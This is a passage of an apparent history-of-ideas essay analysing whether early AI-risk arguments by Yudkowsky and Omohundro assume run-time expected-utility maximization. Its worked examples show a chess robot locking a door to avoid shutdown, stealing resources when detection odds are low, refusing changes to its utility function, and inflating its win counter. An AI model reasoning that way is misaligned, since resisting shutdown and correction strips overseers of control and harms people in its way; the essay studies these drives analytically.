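# Run-time utility maximization in the early AI drive arguments, 2001–2008

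## The texts and the two questions asked of them

Between 2001 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro wrote some of the first extended arguments that an advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran the company Self-Aware Systems and sat on the institute's advisory board. Their subject is now called AI existential safety, which Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. Both men reasoned about a finished machine that has goals and chooses the actions that best serve them. Readers still disagree about whether their arguments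 depend on a particular account of where the machine's goals come from.

### The texts and their dates

The earliest text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is a design document that the institute formally launched on 15 June 2001, after several drafts had circulated. It uses "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to be "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". Yudkowsky writes that the term implies only outward behavior that a person would roughly call friendly, not any particular inner mechanism. Most of the document's nearly 280 pages, however, are about inner mechanisms: how to structure a goal system, how to keep it stable while the AI rewrites its own design, and how to catch its mistakes.

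Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the part of that theory about what a Friendly AI should try to do. He proposed, roughly, that it should act on what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster. He dated the essay May 2004 and added that an unexpected insight had come after two days, though he still thought the text was close to correct.

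Yudkowsky's most widely cited text of the period is probably *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. He had a draft by 6 June 2006, when he answered objections to it in *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), and the most widely circulated version is dated 31 August 2006. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) explains that he had to argue from his own analysis because, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the subject to cite. When he announced the chapter on a mailing list, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. So where the 2001 document and the chapter disagree, the chapter is the better guide to his settled view.

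The texts also include his blog posts from 2007 and 2008. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the long series of essays known as the Sequences during those years. Many of the posts appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he also argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast a self-improving AI would gain power. MIRI reprinted that exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The posts are looser than the chapter, but some discuss evolution at far greater length.

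Omohundro put his case to four audiences in under six months. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, addressed a San Francisco conference on 9 September 2007. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) followed on 24 October, and he led a discussion at the Foresight Vision Weekend on 4 November. The last was a ten-minute talk in Memphis on 3 March 2008, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, later posted as a transcript. Two papers lie behind the talks. "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", which he revised in January 2008, is the fuller treatment. The shorter and better known one is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), from the proceedings of the First AGI Conference, with its argument that almost any goal, even winning at chess, gives a capable machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. (AGI stands for artificial general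 intelligence, a machine with broad rather than specialized ability.)

The AI of those years was very different from the machine in these arguments. Programs played chess, inspected parts on assembly lines and diagnosed some diseases, but each did only its own narrow task. People who hoped for something more general worked on systems such as SOAR, a problem-solving program, and ACT-R, a model of human psychology. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* surveys both. Neural networks were one technique among many, and Omohundro listed them for his San Francisco audience beside evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers. People had hoped early on that a network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting its connections to reduce its errors, would turn out to be intelligent. Yudkowsky's chapter compares that hope to alchemy. Omohundro had in mind a system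 that understands and rewrites its own program. Yudkowsky was mostly writing for programmers who would know, or should know, what they were putting into the machine. Neither was describing a large network that gets its abilities from training on enormous amounts of data.

### Utility, expected utility and training objective

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Omohundro took the idea from economics. His usual example is a chess machine whose utility for any future is the number of games it wins in that future. An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, but it can judge the action by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action.

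EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over its possible outcomes, P is the agent's estimate of their probabilities and U is its utility function. *Run-time maximization* means choosing each action, while acting, because it has the highest expected utility of the actions the agent considers. An agent that compares only two options out of a million therefore still qualifies.

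Some agents maximize utility by consulting an *explicit utility function* stored inside the system when they choose. Others only behave in a way that an observer could describe with a utility function. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a table of positions and replies never computes a utility, yet an observer could say that it maximizes its chance of not losing. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that any sequence of decisions can be explained as maximizing some utility function, though it may be a very obscure one. The distinction affects how to read Omohundro, who says in the Memphis talk both that a rational agent must behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility and that it is critical to represent the utility function explicitly.

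A *training objective* is the score that a training or selection process uses to decide which versions of a system to keep and which to discard. People who breed programs with a genetic algorithm call it fitness, and people who train neural networks usually call it loss and try to minimize it. An agent uses its utility function to score outcomes and choose what to do, whereas somebody or something outside the agent uses the training objective to score the agent itself. The finished agent may contain no trace of the training objective.

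### Two questions and two robots

We can ask how a finished agent chooses and how it got its goals. Run-time maximization is an answer to the first question. Any answer to the second is a *production claim*, for example that a programmer typed the goals in, or that they came from evolution, teaching or training.

Two production claims are much stronger than the rest. The *optimum claim* is that the process ends with a version *s* that has the highest possible score, J(*s*), on the process's objective. The *goal-transfer claim* is that the resulting agent wants what the process scored. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

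As an invented example, two robots, A and B, are low on power at a fork in a corridor. An ordinary charger is to the left, and a faster one is to the right, behind an unreliable door.

Robot A has a utility function that gives the ordinary charger 10, the fast charger 15 and a flat battery 0. It estimates a 0.7 chance of reaching the ordinary charger if it goes left and a 0.4 chance of reaching the fast charger if it goes right. It computes 0.7 × 10 = 7 for left and 0.4 × 15 = 6 for right, so it goes left.

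Robot B has one rule, "turn toward the light". Its builder generated 1,000 steering rules at random, ran each through ten test layouts, and counted how often the robot reached a charger. This rule scored 9 out of 10, more than any other, because a lamp hung above the charger in nine layouts and somewhere else in the tenth. A lamp happens to hang on the left at the fork, so B goes left too.

The two robots make the same turn for different reasons. B's rule is to turn toward the side where its light sensors read higher. It maximizes nothing, since it does not compare outcomes, estimate probabilities or store a number for how good a charger is. One could write a utility function that fits B's movements, such as 1 for every turn toward a lamp and 0 for every other turn, but B does not use that function, and the function would predict nothing that the rule does not already predict.

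Selection also did not find the optimum. Suppose that "follow the charger's hum" would have scored 10 out of 10, and that one random rule in 10,000 does as well. The chance that a batch of 1,000 contains at least one such rule is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Roughly nine in ten such searches would miss every perfect rule, and the builder would keep the best rule found. The goal-transfer claim fails for B as well. The builder scored arrivals at a charger, but selection produced a robot that heads for lamps. If someone moves the lamp, B will follow it until its battery dies.

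A's arithmetic doesn't show where the 10 and the 15 came from. An engineer may have typed them in, or A may have estimated them from a thousand charging sessions. Or the builder may have made 1,000 copies of A with random numbers in place of these two and kept the copy that did best on the test layouts. In that last case, A is a run-time maximizer produced by selection. Its numbers aren't guaranteed to be the best possible, but it makes the same choice at the fork.

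Either of the two strong production claims can also be true without the other. If every test lamp happened to hang over a charger, a rule that follows lamps could score a perfect 10 on the tests and still go wrong in an eleventh layout. It would reach the optimum without goal transfer. A robot that did plan its way to chargers but had poor eyesight might score 8, in which case the goal would have transferred even though the robot fell short of the optimum.

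Yudkowsky drew part of this distinction himself. In the chapter he defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces, and he gives the Toyota Corolla as an example. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms yield a working car, so the designer has hit a very small target. But faster, safer and more efficient cars are possible, so the Corolla is optimized but not optimal. Although the example concerns a human designer rather than a training run, it is a good reason not to read the optimum claim into his text merely because he uses the word "optimization" so often.

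### Why it matters which question an argument answers

AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* includes Yudkowsky's chapter, so its premises still matter today. Some later critics say the classic arguments for AI risk assume that training reaches the best possible score. Every case like Robot B is evidence against an early argument if it depends on that assumption. If the argument depends only on how the finished machine chooses, evidence that training falls short of the optimum does not refute it, but does raise the question of whether training would ever produce such a machine.

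Other critics challenge the run-time premise directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a traditional assumption among alignment researchers that sufficiently advanced AI systems will comply with expected utility theory, even though humans often do not. It questions that theory as a standard of rationality. This objection would have force even if training were perfect, so the two criticisms need separate answers.

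### What can count as evidence of a premise

The plainest evidence is an author's own description of the agent. Omohundro told his San Francisco audience that the agent "chooses the action that has the highest expected utility", which leaves little to interpret. His transcripts are fairly safe to quote; he approved the edited text of the Memphis talk, for instance. But a description does not show whether the conclusion depends on what it describes, since authors include plenty of detail that their arguments never use.

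That requires going through the derivation, removing a premise and checking whether the next step still follows. Suppose someone argues that Robot A will go around a person who blocks the left-hand corridor, provided the detour lowers its expected utility by less than 1, the difference between 7 and 6. The argument relies on A's calculations, so it holds wherever the 10 and the 15 came from, but it does not hold for B.

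Armstrong and colleagues recommend a version of this test for predictions about AI generally, and they let the reader reconstruct assumptions the author made unconsciously. One of their examples is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine could equal a human mind. They found that his argument needs a real program on a real computer to behave like a formal system with instant access to everything it could prove. The argument depends on an assumption recovered this way, but it would be unfair to report that the author believed it.

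The authors address production directly in their passages about evolution and learning, and the exact wording of those passages matters a lot. Silence about training is very weak evidence, because an author who never mentions it has neither asserted nor denied the optimum claim.

Disputes from the period are useful because an author answering an objection has to say which premises he will defend. The main case is the dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky's chapter uses as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard regarded reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, so neither man's summary of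 the other can safely replace the original.

Later readings are good evidence of how people understood these texts, but much weaker evidence of what their authors meant. Experiments on trained models can show whether a present-day system chooses as Robot A does, or whether training gave it the goal its makers scored it on, but they cannot establish what Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 or Omohundro in 2008.

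## How the Friendly AI writings describe an agent choosing its actions

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes goal-oriented behavior as behavior that leads the world toward a particular state. He uses the thermostat as the classic example, since it steers a room toward 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heat at 72. Goal-oriented cognition requires a more complex system, a mind that holds one image of the world as it is and another of the world it wants, and chooses actions whose projected results lead from the first to the second.

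Yudkowsky expected any real-world AI to work by goal-oriented cognition. He allowed that someone could, in theory, build an AI that always took the first option in alphabetical order. He would have accepted this design if it somehow produced stable Friendly behavior, because he cared about results. But such a machine's actions would tend to cancel one another out. As far as humans knew, he wrote, a mind could behave coherently only by modeling reality and the effects of its actions.

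The choices of such a mind depend on its beliefs as much as on its desires. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and knows what water does, puts the sponge in water. A mind that wants a burnt sponge, and wrongly believes that water burns it, does the same. Someone who saw only this action couldn't tell the two minds apart, but they would behave differently once the second mind corrected its belief.

### The causal goal system

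Yudkowsky calls his 2001 design a *causal goal system*. The AI wants a *supergoal* as an end, and wants a *subgoal* only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. If A is desirable and the AI predicts that B leads to A, B inherits desirability from A, and loses it if A stops being desirable or the prediction changes.

One of his examples is an AI that controls a city's traffic, with the goal of reducing congestion. To do that it must model traffic well, which requires at least 512 gigabytes of memory, so the memory becomes desirable too. If the AI found a way to model traffic just as well with half the memory, the other half would no longer be desirable.

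In a Friendly AI, Friendliness is the only top-level supergoal. Even self-improvement is desirable only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. Yudkowsky stresses that Friendliness doesn't overrule the other goals, because a potential goal that doesn't lead to Friendliness never becomes desirable.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of an AI choosing whether to do A. Doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has a desirability of 8.94, so the AI chooses A. He calls the difference, 14.81, A's total desirability. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29.

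Later the desirability of B, a goal that A serves, changes to 10. The change passes back along the chain:

| | Before | After | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability of A itself | 23.75 | 19 | the predicted results of A, including B |
| Desirability of not-A | 8.94 | 8.94 | the predicted results of not doing A |
| Total desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 | A minus not-A |
| Desirability of E | 12.29 | 8.35 | 0.83 × total desirability of A |

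The AI still chooses A, since 19 is more than 8.94. E's value has fallen by about a third, although E itself has not changed.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain why E gets 83% of 14.81 rather than 83% of 23.75, but the expected-utility formula gives the same answer if A won't happen without E. If the AI brings E about, it has a 0.83 chance of 23.75 and a 0.17 chance of 8.94, which comes to 21.23. If it doesn't, it gets 8.94. The gain is 12.29, which is 83% of 14.81. If A had an even chance of happening anyway, E would add only (0.83 − 0.5) × 14.81, or about 4.89, which is presumably why he adds the proviso "all else being equal". With that proviso, passing desirability from goal to goal gives the same result as working out the expected utility of each course of action.

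### The decision process and its only measure

The document's plainest statement of run-time maximization is in its discussion of how a self-modifying program can corrupt its own goals. The example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that wrote new rules for itself and scored their worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of each valuable conjecture. Lenat dealt with this kind of cheating by keeping a small part of the code that the rules couldn't modify.

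Yudkowsky argues that a subgoal cannot cheat in the same way, because subgoals have no power to promote or protect themselves. Every action, including any change the AI makes to itself, comes from a higher-level decision process "whose sole metric of desirability is predicted supergoal fulfillment". Suppose an AI thinks that a subgoal has a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. Raising the stored figure to 100% would make the AI spend more time and resources on that subgoal and less on other goals. The decision process would therefore rate the change as undesirable, provided it predicted far enough ahead to include the damage.

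The sentence leaves little doubt about how the proposed AI chooses, but it describes a machine that nobody had built. Eurisko also modified itself, and one of its rules gained by inflating its own score, so Yudkowsky can't have meant that every self-modifying program chooses this way. He also takes the supergoals as given here. Elsewhere in the document he wants the AI to learn what Friendliness is, partly by questioning its programmers, and an AI could do that while always choosing by the same measure.

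### Subgoals as shortcuts

Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a way to save computation. He called them "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", meaning stored results that the AI doesn't have to work out again. With enough computing power, an AI could do without subgoals and predict separately how well each possible action would fulfill the supergoals.

Chess shows why real programs need the shortcut. Deep Blue relied on brute force, yet it still judged positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features. Pieces have no value in themselves, since the supergoal is to win. But Yudkowsky notes that even searching a billion moves a second would be far too slow to follow every position to a known win or loss.

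He also describes the full calculation in words. In symbols it is:

D(*w*) = Σ *dᵢ* × *fᵢ*(*w*)

D(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × D(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible state of the world, *dᵢ* is the desirability of supergoal *i*, and *fᵢ*(*w*) is how far *w* fulfills that supergoal. The desirability of an action *a* is the average desirability of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. (Yudkowsky describes an integral rather than the sum in the second line, but the two are equivalent if there are finitely many possible states.) The AI takes the most desirable action. This is expected utility with D in place of U, and the formula doesn't include subgoals.

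Yudkowsky then says that a functioning mind would have to be much messier than this neat picture. He holds, as a general law, that any form of cognition one can formalize mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

He also warns that a box named "Goal B" in his diagram of the choice between A and not-A need not be a data structure. He says Goal B may be "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences", and that the diagram resembles the AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. A machine could track desirability to nineteen decimal places, but he thought this would not make it smarter. The 2001 agent therefore has an explicit utility function only in a loose sense. It stores its goals and consults them when it chooses, and he discusses how it represents them in memory, but they need not be a list of outcomes with a number beside each.

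The search for plans also departs from the formula. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could put a plan together using local rules of thumb that take little computing, then check the finished plan once for wider consequences. An AI that is about to drop a refrigerator from a third-story window needs to look further ahead than one that is about to open a bottle of Coke. Checking only the finished plan saves a great deal of computing, because the AI doesn't run the more demanding check on every alternative it considered along the way. Such an AI is still a run-time maximizer if it compares the plans it considers by their predicted results. If the final check only screens out disasters, the AI has chosen an acceptable plan, and perhaps a good one, without looking for the best.

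*Injunctions* are rules that the AI follows even when its picture of the situation seems to favor something else. Yudkowsky would give a Friendly AI a precautionary rule against attacking a human, even if an attack looked like a good idea at the time. He compares injunctions to the habit of leaving for the airport thirty minutes early. The extra time is usually wasted, but if missing a flight means losing ten hours, the habit saves time on average once the chance of needing it is above about 5%. Someone who follows the rule may do worse on a given day but better over a lifetime, partly because the rule covers mishaps that nobody thought to estimate. Yudkowsky therefore treats injunctions as a way of maximizing. He expected that a fast AI could often recheck the reasons for a rule before each use, which people can't do. Still, predicting what this AI would do in a single case requires checking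 whether an injunction applies.

The formula also serves as a standard. Yudkowsky thought that a *seed AI*, an AI designed to improve itself by rewriting its own design, would probably regard its messy goal system as an approximation to the ideal calculation, except for supergoals that don't fit the formula. Such an AI might fall well short of maximizing expected utility at a given time and still use the ideal to decide which of its habits are mistakes.

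### An invariant that survives rewriting

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky writes that Friendly AI requires keeping a "well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system", meaning a property that stays the same however the AI rewrites itself. For example, if an AI replaced its memory, planner and programming language a thousand times and still ranked possible futures in the same order, that ranking would be an invariant. He considered keeping an invariant relatively straightforward in theory. He thought it was harder to choose something nice for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for an invariant that didn't automatically wipe out humanity.

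An AI that rewrites itself could keep the procedure for correcting its goals constant while the goals themselves change. Yudkowsky recalls working out, at about twenty, that if an AI maximizes expected utility, can rewrite itself and has a fixed utility function, it will stop people from changing that function. He concluded that he needed a utility function that people could correct, and a correction procedure that would survive the AI's changes to its own design.

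He adds that at the time he knew the math but not the standard names, so he made up his own. This supports reading "desirability" and "supergoal fulfillment" in the 2001 document as his own terms for expected utility. He was recalling this some years later, but the calculation in the document supports the same reading.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could be dangerous without being a stable maximizer. He lists a self-modifying system with no invariant target, such as directed evolution, among the easy ways to wipe out the human species. The essay requires an invariant target for a Friendly AI, which doesn't show that he expected every powerful AI to have one. He also reserves the term "utility function" for something inside the AI. He writes that an AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces would satisfy.

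Yudkowsky also does not assume that the AI he hopes for would maximize everything. Asked how accurately it would need to predict people's wishes, he guesses that it should *satisfice*, or settle for a good enough solution. It would give human civilization emergency first aid and leave people to decide their own futures. If their wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

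Satisficing and maximizing expected utility can overlap. A utility function could give the same top score to every acceptable future, and an agent that maximized it would have no reason to prefer one acceptable future to another. The agent would still have a reason to make an acceptable future as likely as possible, and might put great effort into raising that probability from 99% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he means this kind of agent or one that stops once things are good enough. He also writes that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so modeling people with them always involves some mismatch.

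### The formula of 2007

Yudkowsky's most explicit account of an agent making a choice is in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a blog post he published on 15 November 2007. The vocabulary had become more standard by then. According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Terminal Value*, a terminal value is what his earlier writings call a supergoal. An instrumental value, like a subgoal, is something an agent wants for its consequences.

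The post describes an ideal decision system with four elements, and the example is a woman with pneumonia whose sibling could give her penicillin:

- a list of possible outcomes, which are that the sister lives or that she dies
- a list of possible actions, which are to give penicillin or not to give it
- a utility function, which assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying
- a conditional probability function, which gives her a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it

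The system works out the expected utility, EU, of each action. Penicillin gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and no penicillin gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The system then picks the action with the highest total:

Choose = argmax over *a* of EU(*a*)

"Argmax" means the action *a* for which EU(*a*) is largest.

Yudkowsky uses the formula to analyze an old argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing he is doing well. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and dying won't make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must have valued that decision above the others. Yudkowsky compares this reply to a programming error in which one type of data is used where another is required. Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. The philosopher first made a claim about which outcomes the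 mother wants, then switched to saying that she preferred one action, which is true of anyone who makes a choice.

Yudkowsky then says that the physical cause of the ideal decider's action is an expected utility, which it has "calculated by evaluating a utility function over imagined consequences". This is run-time maximization with an explicit utility function. The decider imagines its son alive and acts to bring that about, rather than to make itself believe that he is alive.

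This formula has no instrumental values, just as the 2001 calculation has no subgoals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the agent has to work out its probabilities from a network of causes. If B tends to lead to C however one achieves B, an agent that wants C can save effort by looking for ways to achieve B. This shortcut fails when a particular way of achieving B doesn't lead to C. For example, someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket has to get into the car, but won't do it by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. The 2001 document contains the same point as an abstract warning that desirability usually, but not always, passes from one goal to the next.

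Yudkowsky also says that this is an inefficient way to compute real decisions. The formula can handle a plan of many steps only by treating each whole sequence of acts as a single action. With ten possible acts at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A human planner who sees that shooting off a foot is a bad first step can discard every sequence that begins that way, a tenth of the total. The formula alone doesn't allow this, because it doesn't represent the first step separately from the rest of the sequence. Yudkowsky remarks that without such complications, people would simply build a real AI this way.

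The post is therefore a very good guide to what Yudkowsky meant by a goal and a weaker one to how he expected a machine to compute, but it doesn't explain where goals come from. The 1 and the 0 are inputs, like Robot A's 10 and 15, and penicillin would win by 0.9 to 0.3 wherever those numbers came from. Yudkowsky briefly mentions an agent that maximizes only its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of its own and its relatives' genes, and points out that it would eat without needing a separate desire for food. He is describing a possible mind and doesn't claim that natural selection builds such minds.

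### Two kinds of optimization process

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky warned readers that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he wanted to build. He kept using the name, but thought Friendly "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In the essay, this phrase refers to an agent, since the process predicts what people would want and acts on its predictions.

The 2008 chapter uses "optimization process" more broadly. Yudkowsky describes a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner and the rest of biological life in a slightly larger circle around them. Any two AI designs on the map might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. The map lies within a larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in that larger space but not on the map, because it produces complex machinery without having a mind.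 Yudkowsky later groups natural selection with bug-eyed monsters and AIs as nonhuman optimization processes, whose behavior people can't predict by asking what they themselves would do.

Natural selection is one possible explanation of how an agent got its goals. It preserves some organisms' genes and eliminates others, without representing a desired world or comparing options. An AI that weighs its next move is an optimization process in a quite different sense. In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky distinguishes searching possible futures, as a mind does when it plans, from searching possible designs, as happens when something new comes into being. He adds that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, and that calling them optimization processes is an approximation. The term therefore doesn't imply that a system calculates expected utility. For example, Robot B's builder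 was running an optimization process, but the robot it produced didn't maximize anything.

The chapter compares natural selection first to an AI and then to the research that produces one. On the map, natural selection appears alongside the AI as another powerful process that doesn't think like a person. A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky warns that an AI might come about through an "accretion of working algorithms" that its makers don't understand, much as humans came about through the retention of chance mutations. This warning is a weak production claim, and it implies neither the optimum claim nor the goal-transfer claim.

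Some passages about seed AIs are harder to classify because an AI that rewrites itself searches through designs as part of choosing what to do. The 2001 agent would compare possible successors by how well it predicts they would fulfill its present supergoals. Natural selection also selects among designs, but it makes no predictions and has no supergoals. Classifying Yudkowsky's passages about processes that improve minds therefore depends on whether designs are scored against goals the system already has or by an external test.

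## How the drives follow from maximizing utility

Omohundro's chess robot chooses its actions as Yudkowsky's 2007 formula describes, and its utility is the number of games it will win. In his 2008 paper, Omohundro derives several *drives* from this way of choosing actions. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so nobody has to program them in. He argues separately for why a system would have a utility function, but the derivations of the drives require only that it has one.

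### Self-protection

If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so being unplugged is about the worst outcome under its utility function. Any action that makes unplugging less likely therefore raises the robot's expected utility, unless the action lowers it by at least as much in other ways.

As an invented example, suppose the robot expects to win 600 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't. A technician is coming to switch it off, but she has an even chance of changing her mind. The robot could lock the door, which would take time in which it could have won 5 games but would raise its chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9.

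- Doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 600 = 300 wins.
- Locking the door is worth 0.9 × 600 − 5 = 535 wins.

The robot locks the door. It would do so even if that meant 200 fewer wins, because the extra 0.4 chance of staying on adds 240 expected wins.

As with Robot A, the origin of the utility function doesn't change the calculation. A programmer may have typed in one point per win, a breeder may have arrived at that function by keeping the robots that won most often, or the robot may have learned to value wins from years of praise and correction. In each case, the robot compares 535 with 300 and locks the door.

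The process that produced the robot need not have worked well, either. Suppose the breeder selected for wins but got a robot that wants to capture pieces. It expects 6,000 captures if it stays on, and locking the door would lose it 50 of them. It expects 3,000 captures if it leaves the door unlocked and 5,350 if it locks it, so it locks the door even though the goal-transfer claim is false. A robot that plays badly and expects only 60 wins if it stays on also locks the door, because it expects 30 wins with the door unlocked and 49 with it locked. It does so even though breeding fell far short of the best possible player. Only a robot that expected fewer than 12.5 more wins would leave the door unlocked.

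The case of learned values needs a qualification, because a robot may still be learning them while it works. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such an agent must already have some motivations, and that most values would lead it to resist further changes to them. If the chess robot expects its trainers to turn it into a checkers player tomorrow, it no longer expects to win 600 chess games by staying on. That changes its calculation of expected utility, but how it came to value chess still makes no difference.

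A robot that runs fixed habits would not lock the door. It looks up each move in a table, resets the pieces after every game and rolls to its charger when the battery is low. It would still win more games with the door locked, and an observer could work out the same figures, 535 and 300. But the robot doesn't work them out, so it goes on resetting the pieces while the technician reaches for the switch. For this robot, the argument fails at the step from "locking the door would lead to more wins" to "the robot will lock the door".

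A robot like this might still resist if selection had given it a suitable habit. If cleaners often unplugged robots during the breeding, those that rolled away from outstretched hands would have won more games, and the survivors might all do it. But they would not react to a technician who cut the power from the basement. Predicting what such a robot will do in a new situation requires knowing its habits, and its breeding history is a good guide to them. One can predict what the maximizer will do from its goals, beliefs and available actions alone.

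Even a utility maximizer won't protect itself from being switched off if its model of the world leaves out the off switch. Deep Blue compared moves by their predicted results, but it considered only chess moves and modeled only the board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, reads Omohundro's paper as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have". This reading has some basis, since Omohundro told his Memphis audience that the argument covered every system they had discussed at the conference. But he was predicting what those systems would become through learning and self-improvement, once they were powerful enough.

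The derivation also depends on what the utility function contains. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) notes that the chess function gives no negative weight to murder, so the robot may try to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to switch it off. If the function subtracted 300 for locking a person out, locking the door would be worth only 235 and the robot would do nothing. The robot might also do nothing if its utility were the percentage of games won. If it had won 60% so far and expected to continue at that rate, being switched off would leave the percentage unchanged, so it would have no reason to lock the door. Omohundro claims only that most utility functions favor self-protection.

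### Resources, efficiency and self-improvement

Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro argues that having more of these helps with almost any goal. The chess robot would benefit from faster computers, and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro told his San Francisco audience that the chess machine "wants to build a spaceship", because most resources are in outer space.

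The robot can get resources through exploration and trade, or through theft, fraud and murder. Its utility function doesn't favor the harmful methods, but it gives no weight to the harm they do. Suppose a better computer would raise the robot's expected wins from 600 to 650. Renting one would take 20 wins off that total, leaving 630. Stealing one would take off only 5, but the police might catch the robot and shut it down. If the chance of that is 10%, stealing yields 0.9 × 650 − 5 = 580 expected wins, so the robot rents. If the chance is 1%, stealing yields 638.5, so the robot steals. This fits Omohundro's recommendation that people design the society these machines operate in as well as the machines' goals, and his warning against building one machine that is much more powerful than all the others.

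The drive toward efficiency arises because the robot spends resources once to find a better algorithm and benefits in every later game. Omohundro also derives what he calls the resource balance principle, under which the last unit of resources given to each part of a system should add the same expected utility. If another hour of endgame study would add 3 wins and another hour on openings would add 1, the robot should move time from openings to endgames until an extra hour on either would add the same number of wins. He expects the effects of the efficiency drive to be mostly good.

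The robot can also evaluate rewriting its own code in this way. A good change helps in all its future games and a bad one may spoil them, so the robot has reason to study itself carefully first. Omohundro doubts that a built-in aversion to changing its own code would stop it from improving itself. The robot could build an improved copy of itself, or hand its calculations to an outside program, without triggering the aversion. But a robot that disliked improvement by any method would count the copy as a loss too, which is presumably why he says that people would have to word such constraints very carefully.

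### Preserving the utility function

Suppose someone offers to rewrite the robot's utility function so that checkers wins count as much as chess wins. The robot predicts that it would then divide its time and win 300 games of each. The new function would score that future at 600, but the robot still uses the old one, which scores it at 300. Without the change, the robot expects 600 chess wins, so it refuses.

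This step also assumes that the robot judges a changed future by the utility function it has now. A robot that judged each future by whatever function it would have by then would see no loss in switching from chess to checkers. It might even give itself a goal that is trivially easy to achieve. Because Omohundro's robot judges by its present goals, it has reason to keep copies of its utility function in several places, check them for errors and take special care when modifying itself. It can still build helpers with other goals, such as finding faster ways to sort data, if their work helps it play chess.

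Omohundro gives three cases in which an agent might change its utility function. They arise because the function is stored physically, so it takes up space and others may be able to read it.

- The function may refer to itself. His example rewards the total time for which the agent's stored utility function is U = 0. The agent can score only by replacing its function with a constant zero, and then it has no motive to do anything, including changing back.
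- The function may take up much of the agent's memory. The agent might delete a part that it doesn't expect to need, though it could regret this if circumstances changed.
- The agent may want a rival to believe its threats. Carl Shulman suggested this case to him. An agent that adds a term rewarding revenge, even costly revenge, and reveals it to the rival may deter an attack. It has to convince the rival that the term is real.

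Omohundro thought the first two were unlikely in practice. In 2013 he added bargains that agents make under pressure. If the chess robot would otherwise be scrapped, it expects no wins, so the checkers offer, at 300, becomes attractive. In each of these cases, the agent changes its utility function because its present function ranks the change highest. Goal preservation therefore usually results from maximizing utility rather than from a separate rule.

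### The robot that maximizes its win counter

A chess robot has to keep track of its wins, so its memory will contain a counter. The robot could stop playing and spend its time raising the counter to a billion. This plan scores zero if the utility function counts games won, but a billion if the goal is to "make this register as big as possible", in the words of the Memphis talk.

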